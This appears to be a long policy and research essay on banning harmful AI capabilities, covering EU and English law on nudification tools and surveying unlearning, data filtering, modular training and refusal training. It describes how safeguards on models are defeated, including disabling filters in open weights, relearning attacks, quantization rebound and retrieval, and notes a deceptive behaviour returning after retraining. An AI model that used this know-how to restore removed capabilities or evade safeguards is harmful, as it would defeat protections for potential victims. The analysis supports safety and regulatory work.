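| Hosted general model | Breach if the images are foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards inadequate | Probably no offence, unless the circumstances point to intimate images | Probably no offence |
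| Open-weight model, original developer | Depends on what it published, its safeguards and how much alteration was needed | Probably no offence | Probably no offence |
| Open-weight model, person who altered it | Breach if supplied commercially | Offence, unless all reasonable steps taken | Offence if adapted for images of children |

A nudification app is the easy case, but its owner may try to disguise it by renaming it a "swimwear try-on studio" and adding a line to the terms of use telling customers to upload only pictures of themselves. If the EU's ban depended only on purpose, this might work for a while, because a system's intended purpose under EU law is determined largely from the provider's own documents. But the second part of the EU's test considers whether the outcome is reproducible and whether the safeguards are adequate. If an inspector uploads two photographs in a row and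 the app returns a nude each time, the outcome is reproducible, and a line in the terms of use will not count as an adequate safeguard. In England, a reasonable person would disregard the new name for much the same reasons.

The two laws may well treat the hosted general model differently. In the EU, the provider would find it very hard after the Grok incident to argue that nobody could foresee requests to undress people. The case would depend on whether testers could reproduce the images and how the filters compared with the best available. In England, the prosecution would first have to persuade the court that the provider supplied the model "for use as" a generator of intimate images. Most people would not say that about a tool that mainly makes logos, holiday cards and product photographs, even if its filters are poor. A careless but otherwise ordinary provider may therefore break the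 EU ban without committing an offence under section 66I.

However, if the provider later advertised an adult mode, or learned that thousands of people were using the tool to undress strangers and kept supplying it unchanged because subscriptions were rising, a jury might conclude that it was now supplying the tool for that use too. Section 66I does not make clear how far a provider's later knowledge can change a product's originally innocent purpose. If the jury reached that conclusion, the provider would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, which would be difficult if it had ignored the complaints.

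Open-weight models are the hardest case. In the EU, the first difficulty is whether published weights count as an AI system. Article 5 applies to AI systems, so a developer that releases only the weights, without an interface, may argue that it has supplied a model and that the ban doesn't apply. Under Recital 12, the ban should cover at least some open-source releases, but that passage is about systems. The UK ban avoids this problem because a "thing" under section 66I includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, and the last of these plainly covers weights.

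If the release does count as a system, the developer's liability depends on whether the stranger's alteration was a significant technical modification. Retraining the model for weeks on a large collection of pornography surely qualifies, while deleting the line of code that turns on a filter surely doesn't. A developer whose only safeguard is such a filter could therefore be liable. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes what a model produces, falls between these cases. Training one takes some skill, but once it is on a website, anyone can load it in a minute. The developer will point to the work of making the adapter, and an authority will point to how little work it takes to use. The authority's view follows the likely harm more closely. But it would make a developer's compliance depend on files that other people publish after the release, an objection that also applies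 to a capability ban.

In England, the stranger commits an offence under section 66I both by adapting the model and by distributing it, whether or not anyone pays. Under the AI Act, the stranger becomes the provider of a system with a forbidden purpose, but only if they supply it as part of a commercial activity. A site that charges for each picture meets that condition, but a hobbyist who uploads the altered model and earns nothing from it may not, although many copies circulate this way.

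In the UK, a website that hosts the altered model commits no offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. Victims and police can therefore act even when they can't identify the uploader, because once they notify the host, it must remove the file or risk prosecution.

### Vague standards

Providers of general systems have reason to complain that "reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "significant" are open to argument, especially as the fines are among the highest in the AI Act. But if the law instead required a filter to block 99.9% of a published list of requests, providers would tune their filters to the list, and users would soon find requests that were not on it. The vague wording also matters little for the products that do most harm, because a site that offers to undress any photograph would fail any reasonable definition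 of "adequate".

The stronger form of the complaint concerns lawful images. A filter can detect nudity fairly well, but it cannot determine from a picture whether the person in it consented. Few providers of general image generators will want to collect and check consent forms, so most will probably block all realistic nudity of real people, and perhaps much art and medical illustration as well. The exceptions in recital 12 would then be hard to use in practice, except through specialised products that verify consent. This is a real loss, but a modest one for most users, because a general image generator that blocks nudity is still useful for nearly everything else.

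### Enforcement and offshore sites

So far the bigger problem is enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The only site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. These findings come from research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. One of those members, Lena Schilling, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

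The first day is too early to judge whether authorities have failed, since no investigation finishes that fast. But the count shows that the site owners were not worried enough to leave voluntarily, although the regulation had been public since July. One reason may be that most of their traffic comes from outside the EU. The sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, of which somewhat more than six million came from the EU. An owner could block EU visitors and keep roughly five sixths of the audience, so even perfect enforcement there would not put such a site out of business.

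Responsibility for enforcement is also split awkwardly between national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. A case like Grok's would go to the AI Office on both grounds. A nudification app built by a small company on someone else's open-weight model usually goes to a national authority, and some of these are less prepared than others. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reports. So the best-equipped regulator supervises large companies with offices, lawyers and a reputation to protect, while less prepared ones have to pursue sites whose owners may be hard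 to identify. Victims can also go directly to court, but they too need to know whom to sue.

As Jarovsky points out, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, not the higher. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million a year could therefore pay at most €140,000, less than four weeks' revenue. For such a site, the power to take a system off the market matters more than the fine, provided the authority can reach the company that runs it.

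Prison is a stronger threat, but only to people the police can arrest. Section 66I applies to UK nationals and UK companies even when they act abroad, but it does not apply in the same way to foreigners who run a site from another country. Prosecutors could argue that supplying customers in England is an offence committed there, but they would still need to bring the owner to court.

Authorities therefore have to rely heavily on the companies through which users reach the sites. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how nudification apps reach people through their services and what the companies do to prevent it. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. These companies are easy to find and can remove an app or a search result across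 the EU at once. They can't do much about a site whose address people already know, or about an altered model saved on someone's laptop.

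## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

Someone who downloads a model can run it without its filters, so the model would be much safer if it no longer contained the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is an attempt to remove that knowledge after training. If it worked reliably, a developer could comply with a capability ban on, for example, knowledge useful for biological weapons while keeping the model's ordinary uses. It would also be much cheaper than training a new model without the material.

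The best methods of 2026 can make a narrow body of facts hard to recover, but many others mostly hide the facts. All of these methods are much less suited to removing general skills such as persuasion.

### A forget set, a retain set and a trade-off

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something assembles two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as research papers on making viruses more transmissible, and the retain set contains what it should keep. The developer then trains the model further with an objective that disrupts how it processes the forget set and penalises changes in how it processes the retain set. These two aims conflict when harmless and dangerous texts draw on the same concepts, as vaccine research and weapons research do.

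Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing it. They first called the method CUT, then revised it and renamed it RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation. RMU scrambles the activations for dangerous text. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write out its objective, which in simplified notation is:

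L = F + αR

F = average over the forget set of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

R = average over the retain set of Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Training minimizes L. The model's activation for token t is h(t), and h₀(t) is the activation of a frozen copy of the original model. Each sum runs over the tokens of a text. The vector u is a random direction of length one, and c sets how far along u the activations should move. F is therefore small when every token of a dangerous text produces nearly the same meaningless activation, which gives later layers no useful information. R is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. α sets the balance between F and R. Nothing protects the model's other abilities when α is zero, and the model barely changes when α is very high.

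The training changes how the model reacts internally to certain texts, and the developer hopes this makes the knowledge disappear. The formula does not refer to any facts.

### What WMDP measures

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The questions cover precursors to the hazardous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it, because a public test of real weapons instructions would be dangerous.

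Li and colleagues tried the first version of their method on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, its average score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The researchers did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

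They warn that a high score does not prove a model dangerous, since building a weapon also requires combining facts into a long sequence of steps. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help. This second inference is less secure, because a model may fail to pick the right letter when its activations are scrambled, even though the fact is still in its weights. *K-Bench* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that alter weights, saying these methods assume that questions and answers reveal whatever knowledge is left.

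To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak on a larger model, and the model still produced gibberish after seven hours. But they ran the jailbreak on only one question from each of two subjects, and neither check involved training the model further.

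### Removing a fact or hiding it

Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal strictly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, a model might be made to unlearn that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the method truly removed this fact, the model's weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead and then unlearned it. If the weights still depend on the correct date, the method has only hidden the fact.

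To test this, they made Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, unlearn 785 facts from its original training. They then retrained it on 628 of these facts and tested it on the other 157. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about each other. For example, knowing when the Titanic sank does not help anyone guess when the World Health Organization began. Any improvement on the 157 facts should therefore come from knowledge that was still in the model. With RMU and two other unlearning methods, the model needed at most six passes through the 628 facts to recover at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached on the 157 facts after the same retraining.

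Even when the researchers used RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the material to be retained fell to 25%, accuracy on the supposedly removed facts was still high after retraining. Two of the three methods worked much better on invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly beforehand. Tests that use newly taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

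More recent experiments with standard methods show the same weakness. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions after modest retraining. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that three passes of retraining raised the biology score of a Zephyr model treated with another standard method from 26% to 51%. The method proposed in that paper prevented this recovery.

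Six passes through 628 facts is a trivial amount of training compared with what produced the model. If a capability ban counts whatever a model can do with reasonable effort, a provider that relied on RMU would probably still be supplying a model with the forbidden capability, despite a WMDP score close to guessing. Li and colleagues, however, had mainly hosted models in mind, and a provider can prevent outsiders from retraining a hosted model by not offering fine-tuning.

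### Why the knowledge comes back, and the methods of 2026

Two research groups have similar explanations for why retraining can restore unlearned knowledge. A model's activations vary in thousands of directions, but a few account for most of the variation. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined what these directions represent when Llama-3.1-8B processes dangerous biology. The strongest directions correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and to common words such as "the", while the weak ones correspond to specialised content, such as a particular laboratory strain. Standard unlearning mostly changes the strong directions, which damages the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Retraining on similar text soon repairs those directions and makes the specialised knowledge usable again.

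Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, express this in a formula. T steps of retraining undo a share of roughly 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change in a given direction, where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction and c is a constant. If ten steps undo 90% of the change in a high-variance direction, they undo only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

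Both groups therefore aim their changes at the weak directions, which Xiao and colleagues call minor components. RepSelect damps the strongest directions before it changes the weights. Sondej and colleagues tested it on three models and five forget sets, measuring the probability that the model assigned to each token of the right answer. For dangerous biology on Llama-3.1-8B, that probability was 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 during ten passes of retraining. Across the 15 combinations of model and forget set, the reduction that survived retraining was 4 to 40 times larger than with the best of five older methods. MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original.

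Xiao and colleagues instead removed the strong directions from the unlearning objective. They ran a test like Deeb and Roger's on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining the model on four fifths of the removed material and testing it on the rest. Their best combination adds the minor-component technique to two earlier ones.

| Subject and method | Original score | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning (originally 65.1%) |
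|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Cybersecurity, best combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| Biology, best combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The biology score after retraining is barely above guessing and general knowledge is almost intact, which is about as good a result as this kind of test can show. The combination matters, because adding the minor-component technique to RMU alone lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining by less than one point.

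These results are an advance, but they cover limited amounts of retraining. RepSelect's biology test used 282 short texts, and a well-funded group could use many more. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the knowledge eventually returned under every method it tested, and that the methods differed only in how quickly this happened. It used invented facts, and its strongest attack included the forgotten material itself. Anyone who has that material can teach it to a model that was never trained on it, so no developer can guarantee that a model will never acquire the knowledge. A fairer standard is whether an unlearned model recovers the facts faster than a model never trained on them would learn them. Deeb and Roger likewise accept that safety may require only that information is hard enough to reach.

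A legislator could make that standard workable by specifying a subject, an amount of retraining and a maximum test score after that retraining. A provider using the 2026 methods might be able to comply with such a capability ban for a narrow body of facts. Both groups worked with models of at most 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the provider would need to repeat the tests on its own model.

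### Knowledge that returns by accident

Knowledge can also come back without anyone trying to recover it. Many people compress a model to run it on a cheaper machine, rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits to store. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.3000 to 0.3001, rounding may erase the difference. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that compressing unlearned models to 4 bits per weight tended to restore the forgotten material, while 8-bit versions behaved much like the uncompressed unlearned model.

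Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, traced this to how little the weights change. With existing methods, the average change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring values at 4 bits. One method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's biology score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compression raised it to 31.0%, but that model was already useless, scoring below chance on MMLU. The largest rebound in their main comparison was 13.3 points, for Qwen-3-8B on cybersecurity questions.

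Their own method concentrates the changes in about 3% of the weights and enlarges any changes that rounding would erase. It lowered Llama's biology score to 43.0%, and to 39.0% after compression, while the MMLU score dropped by only three points. The forgetting persisted after compression, but 39% is still well above guessing, so the removal was incomplete.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also restore removed knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that forgotten facts could return after training on unrelated material, and that sharing sentence structure with the forgotten material mattered more than sharing its subject. They worked mainly with facts about invented authors. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own business might therefore restore some of the removed knowledge without knowing it.

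This makes it unclear who is responsible under any capability ban. A provider could test its full-size model honestly and pass, and a customer could then restore part of the removed knowledge through routine compression. If a law on dangerous knowledge borrowed the "significant technical modification" test from the EU's ban on intimate images, compression would hardly count as significant, so the provider would have to test the compressed versions too.

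### Fewer hazardous answers, almost the same knowledge

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) shows how far a model's behaviour can diverge from its knowledge. The main version of the method trains a model to assign low probability to hazardous cybersecurity text. A mathematical constraint keeps this training from disturbing how the model handles harmless requests on closely related subjects.

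Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B went from complying with 93 of 519 hazardous test requests (17.92%) to complying with 8 (1.54%), and it still answered all the matching harmless ones. But its accuracy on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The model had almost stopped giving hazardous help, but it could still recognise nearly all the hazardous facts it had before.

The best evidence that this is closer to refusal than to removal is the result for SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused anything before the same treatment. It complied with 98.8% of the hazardous requests before and 99.6% after. Ronchetti did not train any of the models to refuse. The likely explanation is that when technical answers become less probable, a model gives its next most likely response. For Qwen, which had already learned to refuse, that response is a refusal, but SmolLM3 had no such tendency.

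Qwen's new tendency to refuse also weakened when harmless text preceded the request, with compliance rising to as much as 15.8%. On a third model, IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, accuracy on the hazardous questions did fall substantially, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but so did MMLU accuracy, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti also reports that Qwen's accuracy on the hazardous questions did not rise during 100 steps of retraining, but it had dropped by only about one point, so there was very little to recover.

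Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts. Someone who had narrowed a problem down to a few possible answers could still ask the model to pick the right one. The reduction is still valuable for a hosted model, because users see only its replies. A provider could reasonably count it as a safeguard under a conditional ban, but it would achieve almost nothing under a capability ban.

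Unlearning methods in general may have this weakness. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes their failure under retraining to models learning to suppress the target knowledge instead of losing it. An examiner with access to the weights can look for the difference. Sadhu and colleagues trace which parts of a model produce its answers before unlearning, then measure how much those parts have changed. On dangerous biology, one method that redirects the output scored 0.04, meaning those parts were almost unchanged, while their own method scored 1.14. However, a high score doesn't prove removal, because widespread damage to the model can also produce one.

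### Facts and general skills

The most successful experiments concern facts that researchers can list. Deeb and Roger point out that their test does not work for a capability such as coding. The test requires that retraining a model on some items teach it nothing about the rest, but practising one programming task improves performance on others.

Cybersecurity falls between the two. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP partly because some of its questions test skills. Li and colleagues warn that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving approved users, such as security professionals, an unrestricted version of the model. This is sensible, but a strict capability ban would forbid the unrestricted version unless the law made an exception.

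Persuasion is much harder to separate from other abilities. If a developer fills a forget set with sales pitches, campaign speeches and fundraising letters, the model may lose a pushy style and remain just as persuasive. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots change minds largely by supplying many relevant claims, which models also learn to do from textbooks, encyclopaedias and patient leaflets. These texts belong in the retain set, because forgetting them would make the model worse at explaining things.

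Researchers have had some success in unlearning tendencies, but this requires different methods from removing knowledge, and the results are less durable. Atil and colleagues found that an objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxic language by 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for one they designed for toxicity. With RepSelect, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the tokens of abusive answers about animals was 0.128 after unlearning but rose to 0.178 after retraining. Sondej and colleagues argue that even a 13% reduction per token compounds, making a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely. Their calculation applies to one exact wording, however, and a model can express the same abuse in many ways. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a model that had unlearned a deceptive behaviour showed it in at most about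 3% of cases after retraining on ten examples, but in 88.3% after retraining on twenty-five.

Even if the change lasted, a model that no longer insults people unprompted might still be able to write an insult for a character in a play.

Classifying people is an equally poor target for removal. To rate a tenant, a language model reads a file, compares it with criteria and produces a number. It uses the same steps to grade an essay or decide which customer complaint is most urgent. No collection of texts teaches a model to score tenants and nothing else. A developer ordered to remove that ability could train the model to decline such requests, or make it worse at reading and judging all kinds of text.

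## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Data filtering avoids some of the difficulties of unlearning, because a model never learns from documents its developer has left out. Restoring dangerous knowledge takes far more retraining in a filtered model than in one treated with standard unlearning, but a filtered model can still use a dangerous document that someone pastes into the prompt. Filtering also works only for subjects that a developer can recognise in text.

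### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The most detailed public test comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages.

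The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the biology papers that the makers of the WMDP test had selected as close to hazardous knowledge. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. Documents containing fewer than two of them, over 90% of the total, stayed in the training data.

The strict version of the filter removed every document the blocklist flagged. In the main stage of training, it removed 8.42% of about 410 million documents, or about 35 million. Many were surely harmless, because an article about hepatitis vaccines could easily contain two of the blocklist's terms. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A looser version used a small classifier to rescore the flagged documents from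 the last stage of training, which used more scientific text. This cut the share removed from that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

Filtering added only 0.83% to the computing power needed for training, even with the classifier running throughout. The project's training runs came under a contract worth $476,000. A developer who decides to filter after training a model has to pay to train it again.

| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
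|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Looser filter in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the answer options were hidden, the testers compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, and the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered models scored higher when the options were shown, perhaps because they could rule out implausible answers. The researchers had already dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the original WMDP biology test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a legal threshold based on that test would need a version without questions that can be answered by such shortcuts.

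Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. But the unfiltered model was already weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the original biology test. The Llama models in the unlearning experiments started well above 50%. A model that learns more from each document might also learn more from the dangerous documents the filter misses.

### Fine-tuning and open-book questions

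O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. A customer who adapts a filtered model to its own business is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident, whereas this can happen with a model that has undergone unlearning.

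A determined attacker, however, could carry out a full attack of this kind for less than $100 in computing, according to a later estimate by Maiwald and colleagues, whose experiments are described below. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand extra training steps cost little, but think that good training material would be harder to find. WMDP was expensive to assemble, and real weapons information would presumably be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. How well filtering protects a model therefore depends on how much of the removed material is easy to find.

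The main limitation appeared in an open-book test. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper but not without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such a passage by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, also warns that a model can acquire a filtered capability through online retrieval.

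O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the document doesn't need the model. This is convincing if the person needs a single fact, but less so for a novice with ten papers who needs someone to explain them, reconcile them and answer follow-up questions. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, made the filtered models fail the open-book test too. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and an open book together.

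If a capability ban covers everything a model can do with tools and reasonable effort, a filtered model could comply when tested alone but violate the ban once connected to a search engine. The provider of a hosted model controls that connection, but anyone can add a search tool to an open-weight model.

### Better filters and larger models

Anthropic has tried filtering for its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell slightly, from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the drop.

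The paper also found that a classifier's test results can be misleading. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the filter useless when added as a second check, and the model's score on hazardous knowledge rose slightly. A filter's accuracy at sorting documents is therefore not enough to show that it reduces what a model knows.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried a finer filter that removes individual tokens from otherwise useful documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The token filter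 also made relearning medicine 13 times slower than the unlearning method RMU did, but it slightly weakened the model's performance in biology.

The effect of filtering grew with model size in these experiments and in a 2026 study of specialised biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance for at most $80 of computing. Most of these sequences are public, so attackers would have little of the difficulty finding data that O'Brien and colleagues rely on.

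Both groups measured the training needed for recovery as a share of the original training run. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models got larger, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose. Nobody can yet say with confidence how durable filtering would be in a leading commercial model, because the largest model of disclosed size in these experiments is still the 6.9-billion-parameter one from 2025.

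### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A filter that misses 2% of a million dangerous documents still leaves 20,000 in the training data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced an alternative that lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines that knowledge to a part of the network the developer can later delete.

Training normally adjusts every weight after each batch of text to reduce the model's errors. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small group of weights for the dangerous subject and change the procedure according to the label on the text:

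- On text labelled dangerous, only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled safe, the reserved weights are off, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- On text without a clear label, all the weights change as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This also removes most of what the model learned from unlabelled dangerous text, because the reserved weights already handle that subject and absorb much of the new learning about it. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on less than 2% of that unlabelled text.

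The researchers also removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a strictly filtered model, but only 50 steps after RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a model after training. Their own method slowed the learning of other subjects by about 5 to 6%.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced a set of models that would have taken five runs with filtering. The results stayed close to those of filtering across model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

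When only half the data was labelled, the modules removed knowledge clearly better than the filter did. With a module switched off, the model handled the removed subject as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. The model with the module switched off was still far from ignorant of the subject, although much of its remaining ability probably reflects general skill with language.

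A provider could delete the virology module before publishing a model's weights and keep it available to approved laboratories on its own servers. That would suit a conditional ban better than a strict capability ban.

### Training a fresh model from an unlearned one

Filtering and removable modules both require the developer to choose the subject before training. If a regulator adds a subject later, distillation may help. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

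In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model that knew Korean to imitate one that had never seen any. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but when fine-tuned, the first model regained Korean much faster than the second learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the second, learned Korean about as slowly as the second did. An auditor who compared only the models' outputs would therefore have missed the first model's latent capability.

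The practical method is to unlearn the subject first and then distil the unlearned model into a fresh one. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy instead of entirely random weights:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α damages the old weights more, while β sets the strength of the noise. More damage makes the knowledge harder to recover, but repairing the model through distillation then takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as perfect filtering, but used 60–80% of the computing power and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

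Those figures come from small models that were trained to forget Korean or multiplication and division. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma-2-2B, the method made relearning harder but lowered the general-knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text. If a developer already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, unlearning first would add little cost.

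### What a filter can recognise

Filtering works best for narrow technical knowledge, which is concentrated in relatively few documents that use unusual terms, and which most people never need. For example, a developer can recognise Lisp code and leave it out while keeping other programming languages. General coding ability is poorly suited to filtering because a model can learn it from any programming language, and losing it would spoil many products that use the model.

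Filtering is much less effective against harmful tendencies than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

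Manipulation and tenant rating are as hard to filter out of training data as they are to unlearn. Novels, advice columns and history books show how people flatter, frighten and mislead each other, and school reports and film reviews show how to judge by criteria. Removing all of these texts would leave very little to train on.

Even with suitable subjects, a model may work out some of what the filter removed. This is hard for purely experimental results, such as which of fifty strains survived a treatment, but easier for procedures that follow from textbook chemistry. Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence of such transfer. After fine-tuning on measurements from non-viral proteins alone, their filtered model made up 63% of its original shortfall in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

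Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could reverse in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed documents or from examples found by search. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the subject, giving a monitoring system more chances to detect it. Such monitoring would not help with an open-weight model running on a private computer.

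### What a law could require

Some developers already filter the data they train their models on. The makers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out many viral genomes or proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as general models trained on filtered data. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says the model's developer filtered out sexual content and some personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

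A law could reasonably go further and require a provider to record which subject it filtered, how it chose the documents, what share it removed and how many hazardous documents the filter missed in a labelled sample. The provider could then report the model's scores on the subject before and after a stated amount of fine-tuning, and with relevant documents in the prompt. To show that the filter caused any difference, it could train two small models, one with the filter and one without, since training a second, unfiltered version of a leading model would be far too expensive. Some of these records would have to stay confidential, because a complete list of removed documents would help an attacker find hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs for a similar reason.

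A law could not sensibly require proof that a model will never have dangerous knowledge, because such proof is no more feasible after filtering than after unlearning. The provider also cannot test every document that users might supply. A capability ban that capped test scores after a stated amount of retraining would therefore also have to specify whether the tester may use a search engine.

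## Refusal training and output filters

Most developers leave dangerous knowledge and skills in their models and try to stop people from using those abilities. For a hosted model, they combine refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and replies, and monitoring of customers' accounts, none of which removes the abilities themselves. The best of these safeguards were far harder to defeat in 2026 than in 2024, though they also block some legitimate work in biology and computer security.

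### What each layer changes

In refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with refusals and adjusts the model's weights until the model declines similar requests. This training is the only one of the three layers that changes the model itself. It makes refusals more likely but leaves mostly intact the knowledge the model would have used to answer.

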